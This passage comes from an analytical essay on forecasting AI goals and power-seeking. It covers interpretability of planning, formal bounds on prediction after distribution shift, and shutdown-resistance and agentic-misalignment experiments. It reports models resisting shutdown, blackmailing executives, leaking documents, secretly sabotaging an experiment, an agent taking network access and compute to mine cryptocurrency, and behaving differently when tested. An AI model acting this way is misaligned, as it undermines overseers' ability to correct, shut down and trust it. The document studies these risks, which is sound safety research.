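However, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares several complete plans and chooses the one with the highest value. They looked for a stored value for each plan and didn't find one, though they have low confidence in this negative result. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains what the network does instead. Some of its activity represents the direction in which it will push a box from each square. These directions form paths, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and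 backwards from the targets, while obstacles suppress them. The connections that extend the paths also contain part of a world model, because they represent how each push changes a box's position.

### What a plan shows about a goal

The Sokoban network plans towards a result, though researchers have found no utility function in it. In Stockfish, a programmer can replace the part that scores positions without changing the search. The Sokoban network seems to have no such part. Its goal depends on the target squares in the picture it receives and on connections that build paths back from them. We can see which squares it plans towards, so its goal is partly readable, but it is not explicit because nobody has found a distinct part that makes those squares desirable.

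This supports the earlier suggestion that a system can reason backwards from a result to useful steps without a utility function, but it doesn't follow that the system will seek power. The part of the network's world model that researchers have found represents pushes on a board, so extending a path backwards from a target can only add more pushes. If a coding agent planned in a similar way, its world model might include credentials, machines and the engineer who can switch it off. Its plans could then include acquiring machines as a step towards working software.

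A plan also doesn't identify the goal behind it. An agent that plans to start twenty machines may want to finish the repair, get a high score, or keep the machines for later, and the first several steps could be the same in each case. A plan doesn't show that a goal will last, either. The Sokoban network plans for one level at a time, and researchers would need different evidence to show that an agent's aims carry over from one task to the next.

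Developers may still be able to predict power-seeking from a system's plans without knowing its goal. If a probe on the coding agent worked as well as the one on the Sokoban network, they could stop the agent when they saw that it was about to start the machines. The evidence from GPT-OSS-20B suggests that plans are much harder to detect in a language model. The probe would also miss an agent that starts machines out of habit, without planning to.

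### A blind test

Suppose one team trains forty copies of a coding model, rewarding twenty for working software and twenty for the number of machines they keep running. The team gives every copy ordinary repair tasks where extra machines help, and keeps only the copies that behave alike on them. A second team, which doesn't know how each copy was trained, then has to sort the remaining copies into the two groups using only the ordinary repair tasks and the copies' internal activity. Finally, the first team gives each copy tasks where extra machines are useless and checks whether it starts them anyway.

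If the second team correctly predicted what nearly all the copies would do, it would have found activity inside them that their behaviour on ordinary repairs doesn't reveal. It could then edit that activity in one of the copies that gather machines. If that copy began to leave useless machines alone, in kinds of work the team hadn't used to design the edit, the activity would be causing the gathering and functioning much like an explicit goal. If the predictions succeeded but the edits didn't, the team would have a useful warning sign but wouldn't know whether it had found the goal. If the team could sort the copies only by watching them on the new tasks, goals would be measurable from behaviour, but only in situations where they affect what the copies do.

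The team should also compare its predictions with a baseline that leaves out goals and predicts that each copy will repeat its past behavior. If the baseline did as well on the new tasks, ascribing goals to these systems would not improve the forecast. Goals that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so the goal-based predictions would also have to beat the baseline on ordinary coding agents before a company relied on the method.

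## How far past behaviour fixes behaviour in new situations

Even if developers find the goal that best predicts what their coding agent has done so far, they still have to predict what it will do in new situations. Researchers call this change of situation a distribution shift. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much we can learn from past behaviour about behaviour after such a shift. They start with a system whose goal is known exactly, which should make it much easier to predict than a language model. Even for this system, a complete record of past behaviour may not let us rule out even one action after the shift.

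### What the observer may assume

Bellot and colleagues make three assumptions about the system:

- It chooses as if it consulted a world model made up of causes and effects. No separate part of the system has to contain this model, as long as the model accurately describes its choices.
- The world model is right about what each action leads to in the setting where people observed the system. They call this grounding.
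- It takes the action with the highest expected value of some quantity that the observer can measure, such as the share of patients who recover.

The observer has seen what follows each available action, but can't see the world model. To make a prediction, the observer works out what the system would do under every world model that fits these assumptions and the data. A system is weakly predictable if there is at least one action it would not take under any of these models. It is strongly predictable if ruling out all such actions leaves only one. When there are just two actions, a weakly predictable system is also strongly predictable.

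Weak predictability may be enough for safety. A company may not care how its coding agent repairs software, as long as it can be sure the agent won't start machines that nobody assigned to it.

### Two treatments and two world models

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell them apart and sees only how often each combination of treatment, blood pressure and result occurs.

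| Patient type | Blood pressure | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 2 | Low | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 3 | Low | Recovers | Stays ill |
| 4 | High | Recovers | Recovers |
| 5 | Low | Stays ill | Stays ill |

Treatment A cures two types in five and B cures three, so the system normally chooses B. Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure high. The data show how types 1 and 4 respond, because their blood pressure was high already. They don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond with high blood pressure. Two world models can agree on everything anyone has observed and still disagree about these patients:

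| Patient type, taking the drug | Model 1, A | Model 1, B | Model 2, A | Model 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays ill | Recovers | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 2 | Stays ill | Stays ill | Recovers | Stays ill |
| 3 | Stays ill | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |
| 4 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| 5 | Stays ill | Recovers | Recovers | Stays ill |
| **Share who recover** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

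A system with Model 1 would choose B, while one with Model 2 would choose A. We couldn't tell which model the system has from data on another million patients without the drug.

### Deriving the bounds

The preference gap of B over A is the recovery rate the system expects with B minus the rate it expects with A. If the gap is positive, the system chooses B. We can find its lowest possible value in three steps:

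1. With B, types 1 and 4 recover. Types 2, 3 and 5 might all stay ill, so the lowest possible rate is 0.4.
2. With A, type 4 recovers and type 1 doesn't. Types 2, 3 and 5 might all recover, so the highest possible rate is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.
3. The gap of B over A is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

In the other direction, A cures at least 0.2 of patients and B cures at most all of them, so the gap of A over B is at least −0.8. We could rule out a treatment only if the other's gap over it were above zero even in the worst case. Neither gap is, so the system might choose either treatment. Without the data, both bounds would be −1. We can't raise the −0.4 bound without more data or further assumptions, because Model 2 fits all the data and has exactly that gap.

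The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let q be the share of patients who had high blood pressure before anyone took the drug, and let r_A and r_B be the recovery rates among those patients with each treatment. Then:

lowest gap of B over A = q × (r_B − r_A) − (1 − q)

The first term comes from patients we have already seen in the new condition. The second assumes the worst case for everyone else. In the example, q is 0.4, r_A is 0.5 and r_B is 1, which gives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

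### When the new condition was already common

Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the patients already had high blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them. The lowest possible gap is now 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. B does better than A in every world model that fits the data, so we can predict that the system will choose B. With these recovery rates, the lowest possible gap is positive when q is above two-thirds. Even if B always worked for patients with high blood pressure and A never did, q would still have to be above one-half.

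This requirement is hard to meet when predicting behaviour in rare situations. Suppose a coding agent found spare credentials in 5 per cent of its past tasks, and a company now plans to leave them in every task. When credentials were there, the agent always repaired the software if it looked for more machines and succeeded half the time if it didn't. Even if we knew that it cared only about working software, the lowest possible gap in favour of looking for machines would be 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.925, so we couldn't rule out that it would not look for more machines.

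The past tasks with credentials may not show what the agent will do when it finds some, because those tasks may have been unusual. If credentials turned up only in large projects, where extra machines help most, the agent might have no use for them in a small one. The bound allows for the most extreme difference of this kind.

It also shows only what we can rule out for certain. In the medical example, the data leave six results unknown, one for each of the two treatments in each of types 2, 3 and 5. There are 64 ways to fill them in. B does better in 42 of these, A does better in 7, and the two tie in 15. Someone who considered all 64 equally likely would bet on B, although the bounds rule out neither treatment. Assuming they are equally likely has the same weakness as counting possible goals, but a forecaster who knew which world models training tends to produce could do much better than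 the bounds suggest. Bellot and colleagues accept that not assigning probabilities to the models may be a limitation of their work.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems won't be exactly right about the effects of their actions, so Bellot and colleagues also allowed the system's probability for any event to be wrong by up to 0.1. They looked for the worst case by generating random probabilities and keeping those close enough to the truth. The bounds fell to −0.55 and −0.88. A random search can miss the most extreme case, and direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9 if the probabilities for each treatment can be wrong by up to 0.1.

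A system may also ignore small differences between actions. We can then rule out an action only by showing that another is better by more than the system might ignore. In the case where 80 per cent of patients had high blood pressure, the gap of 0.2 would no longer rule out A if the system might ignore differences of up to 0.25.

Finally, the system may pursue a proxy, a goal that resembles the measured one but isn't the same. For example, it might have learned its own idea of what a healthy patient is. Suppose that among patients who recover, the system considers at least a share α healthy. The bounds then become:

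- lowest gap of B over A = α × 0.4 − 1
- lowest gap of A over B = α × 0.2 − 1

The numbers 0.4 and 0.2 are the shares of all patients who had high blood pressure and recovered with B and A, respectively. If α is 0.9, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If α is 0, both are −1, and we learn nothing from the data about what the system will do.

| What we assume about the system | Lowest gap, B over A | Lowest gap, A over B |
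|---|---|---|
| Exact world model, known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| World model wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Proxy goal, α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy goal, α = 0 | −1 | −1 |

### When nobody knows the goal

The last row of the table matters most for a system with no explicit objective. If the coding agent's developers can assume nothing about how its goal relates to what their graders rewarded, any action might best serve that goal. Even if the agent's world model were flawless, a perfect record of its past behaviour would not rule out any action in a new situation.

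A strong link between the two goals may not be enough either. The bound for a proxy goal can never rise above zero, since α and the share of patients who recover can't exceed 1. This limit exists because α describes only the patients who recover. The system might also count patients who are still ill as healthy, and it could then rate A as perfect.

To make a prediction, we need a link in both directions. Suppose again that 80 per cent of patients already had high blood pressure, and that the system's idea of health correctly classifies 90 per cent of those who recovered and 90 per cent of those who stayed ill. By the system's own standard, B then succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and A at most 64 per cent (0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.2). The 0.2 is for the patients whose response we don't know. We could again predict that the system would choose B.

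The same is true of the coding agent. An agent that wants its tests to pass will value nearly every working repair, so α will be high. But it may value a faked test result just as much. Its developers therefore need to know how it treats failures that look like successes, which they can't learn from a record of good repairs.

All these results assume that the system maximises something. An agent made up of narrow habits might not. The bounds then wouldn't apply to it, and its behaviour could be even harder to predict, or it could be easier. Bellot and colleagues point out that developers might train a system never to take certain harmful actions, whatever the expected benefit. If training had reliably taught the coding agent never to use unassigned machines, its developers could rule out its starting the twenty machines, even if they didn't know its other goals.

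### Changes that nobody has described

In the example with the drug, both the observer and the system know exactly what has changed. A company that moves its coding agent to a new customer may know only that the customer's network is different. Bellot and colleagues prove that if a system knows which part of its environment has changed but not how, we can't rule out any action. The lowest gap is −1 for every pair of actions, whatever the data, because the system's world model could include any assumption about what the change does.

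Even limited information about the new setting can help. Suppose the medical system moves to a group of older patients. We know that 90 per cent of them have high blood pressure, compared with 40 per cent before, but we don't know why or how else they differ. For those with high blood pressure, the gap of B over A is at least −0.55, though the bound for A over B is still −1. If all the older patients had high blood pressure, the bounds would be −0.4 and −0.8, as with the drug. The method for these cases isn't exact, so the system may be more predictable than these bounds imply.

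### Recovering a world model from behaviour

So far, the observer has only watched the system. Someone who can choose the system's goals can learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, we can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone. Their theorem has conditions on the environment, the agent and the goals:

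- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see its current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent always makes the same choice after the same history and goal.
- The goals are sequences of up to n steps, where n is at least 2, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

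Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate we get from the agent's choices. Then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose we want to estimate how often a command works. We ask the agent either to press a left-hand button and then run the command 20 times with at most 10 successes, or to press a right-hand button and then run it 20 times with more than 10. The agent can't affect how often the command works, so a competent agent presses the button for the more likely result. We then repeat the question with 11 in place of 10, then 12, and so on. If the command works 70 per cent of the time, the best choice changes from right to left at 14, which gives an estimate of 14/20, or 0.7.

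If P is one-half and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps give an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the error may reach 0.14. The theorem is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the error for a perfect agent with the same goals may reach 0.02, so the agent might behave as if the event never happened. A coding agent could therefore do well at ordinary tasks without having learned what happens when an engineer tries to switch it off, if that is rare enough.

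Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent that pursues only goals it must achieve at the next step, so the result depends on the agent being able to pursue longer goals. They tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

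This result gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that competence at long tasks requires knowledge of how the world works. If a coding agent can achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps on a company's network, its policy must contain much information about that network, probably including what the credentials do. But Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. It also doesn't establish what the agent would pursue beyond the goals people give it.

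### Why the two results are compatible

Bellot and colleagues show that behaviour may not reveal a system's world model, while Richens and colleagues recover one from behaviour. The results don't conflict, because Richens and colleagues can give the agent thousands of different goals, whereas the medical system has only one. The model that Richens and colleagues recover also describes how the environment behaves as it is, not how it would behave after someone changed it. They point out that an agent needs to know more to cope with changes in its environment than to achieve new goals in the same one. For example, if two things always change together, an agent can plan perfectly well without knowing which causes the other, until someone intervenes on one of them.

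Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do, and to agents that can't see everything around them. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below one-half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average. It shows what an agent's memory must contain but doesn't give a way to extract it.

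The requirement that the agent be good at everything is harder to avoid. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is imperfect and considers only its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal long enough that the agent will fail more often than that. They therefore check which parts of the environment an agent handles well, and recover its world model only for those parts. In a 625-square maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were in parts that had passed the check, but often went round in circles when the researchers put a pen and paper in parts that had failed.

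Lu and colleagues show that whenever an agent does badly, we can construct a false world model that makes its behaviour look competent. This makes restraint hard to interpret. If the coding agent leaves the twenty machines alone, it may be respecting its limits, or it may wrongly believe that the credentials have expired. In the second case, it might start the machines as soon as it learned that the credentials still worked.

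### What data would narrow the bounds

If two world models both fit one kind of data perfectly, more data of that kind won't tell them apart. *SIFT* (2026) proves a similar result for methods that test a system by changing its inputs. No number of these tests can distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically to every change the tester can make.

The most useful step is to create the new condition deliberately. If developers put credentials in a random half of tasks, the tasks with credentials will be typical of all the tasks. The developers can then directly compare how well the agent does with and without extra machines, and no longer have to assume the worst case. Doctors could do the same by giving the blood-pressure drug to randomly chosen patients.

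When several things will change at once, experiments that change only some of them can help predict behaviour. Suppose the company plans to leave credentials in every task and stop monitoring the agent. If both conditions held in only 20 per cent of past tasks, and the success rates were the same as before, the lowest possible gap in favour of looking for machines would be 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.7. If developers then run an experiment with credentials in every task, and 90 per cent of those tasks are unmonitored, the lowest possible gap becomes 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is enough for a prediction if the goal is known. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such experiments never makes the bounds worse.

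Causal knowledge can replace some experiments. If developers know that project size is the only thing that affects both whether credentials turn up and how much extra machines help, they can compare projects of similar size. Bellot and colleagues show that such knowledge tightens the bounds.

Developers can also look for the point at which a system switches from one choice to another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how this works in an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. Suppose a standard treatment cures 60 per cent of patients, and a new one works only for patients with a hidden condition. The experimenters vary how common the condition is and tell the system each time. If the system switches to the new treatment once 75 per cent of patients have the condition, its world model must give that treatment a cure rate of 0.6/0.75 = 80 per cent among patients with the condition.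 By repeating this with many different changes, the experimenters can recover the causes and effects in the system's world model. But they need to know that the system's goal is to cure patients, since many combinations of goal and world model fit the same choices.

It also helps that the experimenters tell the system what they have changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that methods of this kind give the agent an explicit label for its task or setting and then vary the label. A coding agent usually has to infer its situation from the files it reads, so its developers may not know what it has inferred.

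For some systems, researchers can use internal data as well. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts a world model from an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. This worked even for agents trained on only a handful of reward functions. In one case, the agent had learned only to move a simulated arm to given positions, but the extracted model was good enough to train a nearly optimal policy for reaching given speeds. To use this method, researchers must be able to read these estimates and know the reward for each set. A language model may not have such estimates, so its developers would first have to find something inside it that plays the same role.

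## What behavioural tests of current models forecast

A forecaster can also put a system in many situations, count how often it takes some action, and predict that it will keep taking that action about as often. This method doesn't depend on the system's goals or world model, so it suits a coding agent with no readable objective. But past behaviour guarantees very little when future situations don't resemble the tested ones.

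### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown. As Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thirteen models worked through maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message told the model that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

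Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Changing the instructions was more informative. When the user told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the user told it to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and 2 per cent of the time when the instruction took priority over all others.

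Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, a rise from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The two accounts may describe different set-ups, since Palisade sometimes put the instruction in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

### Whether ambiguous instructions explain the resistance

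Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment to find out why models resisted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with directions on how to comply | 100% |
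| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs, but it didn't necessarily sabotage the shutdown in all the others. The test counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, even an attempt to hand in finished answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

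The best way to separate self-preservation from finishing the task is to move the shutdown to after the task. A model that resists only to finish its work then has no reason to resist, but one that values staying on still does. Telling the model that it will be wiped gives it more to lose without changing the task. But in that version the model also had clear orders to comply, so the result shows only that any wish to survive was too weak to override them.

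In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the experiment, and it worked less well than their own. According to Live Science, Palisade considers ambiguous instructions and survival behaviour possible causes, but thinks they "can't be the whole explanation". Palisade also found that telling models they would never run again modestly increased sabotage in those that already resisted (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SurvAIval*), which suggests some self-preservation. A weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions usually override, would fit both teams' results.

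In the comments on the DeepMind essay, a member of the team calls the observed behaviour narrow instrumental convergence, meaning that the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. A critic replies that this is dangerous enough, because an agent that works out anew in every session that staying on is useful will resist shutdown in every session, even without a lasting goal. The team member answers that if instructions can set an agent's goal for a session, they can also set limits. This is plausible for limits that somebody has thought to write down, but the engineer in the example gave the coding agent no instructions about the spare credentials.

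### Threats of replacement

Some models resist replacement even when nobody has given them a goal to protect. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes a 2025 study in which 16 models managed a fictional company's email. The models learned that the company would replace them that day, and also learned a secret they could use to blackmail the executive responsible. In one version, they had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's plans. In another, they had no assigned goal and their replacement had the same priorities as they did. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which four of the models attempted blackmail:

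| Model | Threat and conflicting goal | Threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

No model attempted blackmail when it faced neither a threat nor a conflicting goal. The assigned goal therefore seems to explain GPT-4.1's behaviour but not most of Opus 4's. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes in such cases, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the situation.

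Anthropic also gave Opus 4 eight goals, in four opposed pairs, and a chance to leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal. Opus 4 leaked documents at least sometimes with every goal, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. But the rate ranged from 2 per cent for a goal about ethical principles to 84 per cent for one about individual autonomy. Someone who knew only that Opus 4 had a conflicting goal could have predicted that it would sometimes leak documents, but not how often.

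These rates would be a poor forecast of ordinary use, because Anthropic revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more and tried to close off the harmless alternatives. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found scheming almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal, and that businesses' prompts almost never stress it. However, a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models sabotaged the shutdown of other models even when prompts contained no such language.

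### Newer tests with many more situations

Thorstad objects that Palisade studied a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Tests from late 2026 cover many more tasks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of agents doing programming and other computer work. It tested seven recent models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator.

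The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in sessions with real developers. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, at 11.7 per cent on the command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

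In all three settings, failure was least common when models were told that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the work. This suggests that models mostly continued in order to complete the task, though this request also made no mention of terminating the agent. When models gave a reason, they often said that the task took priority, that they had nearly finished, or that they doubted the request was genuine.

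Doubting a request to stop can be sensible. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply in 23 per cent of the command-line tests when it could not check the request's signature, and in none when it could. But it also stopped for only one of 32 fake requests hidden in files and query results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A test that counted every refusal as power-seeking would penalise Fable 5 for the same caution that protected it from the fake requests.

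Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates with a different design. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person asked an agent to make a decision about itself, such as handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own mistakes. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, including arguing and stalling. Fifteen models did this in 26.4 per cent of runs, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of those runs, the person didn't get what they needed.

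Requests to give up access or computing power met the most resistance, at 69 per cent. This result is the closest to the coding agent's situation, but it concerns keeping resources, whereas the agent would be acquiring the twenty machines. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of two motives. Only making the consequences for the agent less severe reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced the cases in which they cited the task.

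Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, which put pressure on the agent. When Biyani and colleagues interrupted ordinary work instead, the model failed to comply in at most 1.1 per cent of tests in any setting with signature checks. The studies' definitions differ, but a gap this large also reflects the different situations they tested. A company can therefore use either figure as a forecast only if it knows which kind of situation its agent will meet.

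In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that a model's low rate may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to provoke it. They add that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so the 2025 figures no longer describe its current models.

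### An agent that took computing power during training

Few of these tests measure whether an agent will acquire something new, but *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the ROME agent from a team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba, documents a case from training. The agent gained unauthorised network access and used computing power meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Its task instructions didn't call for this, and it didn't need to do it to complete the tasks. The team’s firewall had raised alarms about the training servers, which the team first attributed to a possible configuration error or outside attacker. When the alarms kept returning, the team matched them to episodes in which the agent was running code.

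The report calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to the old warning about convergent instrumental goals. The three views would have made different predictions:

- **Competence alone:** Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected a capable enough agent to try to gain access and resources. This describes the general kind of behaviour correctly. But cryptocurrency was no use for the agent's tasks, so the case fits their explanation only if the agent was also steering towards something else.
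- **Nothing follows without the goal:** Shah, Bales and Thorstad would have made no prediction from competence. The case doesn't refute them, but a company that relied on their view alone would have had no warning.
- **Training:** Mallen and Shlegeris would have asked whether episodes with unauthorised access scored better than others. If so, the behaviour should have become more common as training continued. The alarms instead recurred with no clear pattern over time, which is weak evidence against this explanation. The agent might also have been imitating text about people who break into servers, as the persona account would suggest.

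The team could compare the scores of episodes with and without mining, and check whether the agent used the proceeds. The case shows that such behaviour can happen without a request, but not how often it would happen in other agents.

### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose developers give the coding agent spare credentials in 3,000 test runs and it never starts the extra machines. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

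(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The bound is about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, it is 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs without a case | 95% upper bound | Cases this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | about 139,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

A model that has no failures in 3,000 test runs could still fail about 1,000 times in a million runs. DeepMind's 1,000 runs, all compliant, are compatible with up to three failures per thousand. Both estimates assume that the test runs are a fair sample of future use. If all 3,000 runs repeat one scenario, we learn a lot about that scenario and little about others.

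### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Counting treats every run as a yes or a no, which wastes information. A prompt that produces misbehaviour 1 per cent of the time will usually look as safe in one run as a prompt that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability of misbehaviour for each prompt and look at how the highest probabilities grow as they test more prompts. Let p(n) be the probability for a prompt at the top 1/n of the ranking. For large n, they expect that:

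log(−log p(n)) = c − k × log n

They fit the constants c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Along this line, −log p for the top prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts, n, grows tenfold. Suppose the top prompt in 100 leads the coding agent to start the machines with probability 0.1 per cent, and the top prompt in 1,000 with probability 1 per cent. −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third twice more, the probability is 4.6 per cent for the top prompt in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the top prompt in 100,000, so the developers could expect a serious problem at a scale they hadn't tested.

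Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also tested power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself or important information elsewhere. In these tests, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it to choose between two actions.

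The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. When no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the bad answer the more likely one were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

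This improves on reporting zero cases. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an answer in a quiz is very different from acquiring machines. They also drew their test prompts and their larger samples from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when people start using a model for something new.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their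 final forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Thirteen of these changes involved kinds of content that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered. The method predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the usual tests did so for 7.

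The method did less well against a simple baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their method would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but the results didn't support it. The method did better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score. It was more useful in the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially, doing better than the baseline in 8 of them.

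The least accurate forecast was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product.

Such differences matter more for a coding agent, whose actions depend on files, networks and the results of earlier commands. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI's own coding agents, another model imitated the tools' responses. When the imitating model had enough information about the original situation, a model asked to pick out the real record did no better than chance. Developers could use this method to test whether an agent would start unassigned machines, without giving it access to real ones.

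A simulation could still miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a single case. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessor didn't have.

### When models recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of records from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise shutdown tests as tests when they were built from real developer sessions.

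A forecast can be biased in either direction when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs when it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it said it was being tested. If these stated beliefs guided its behaviour, ordinary tests, which a model may recognise as tests, could underestimate the danger.

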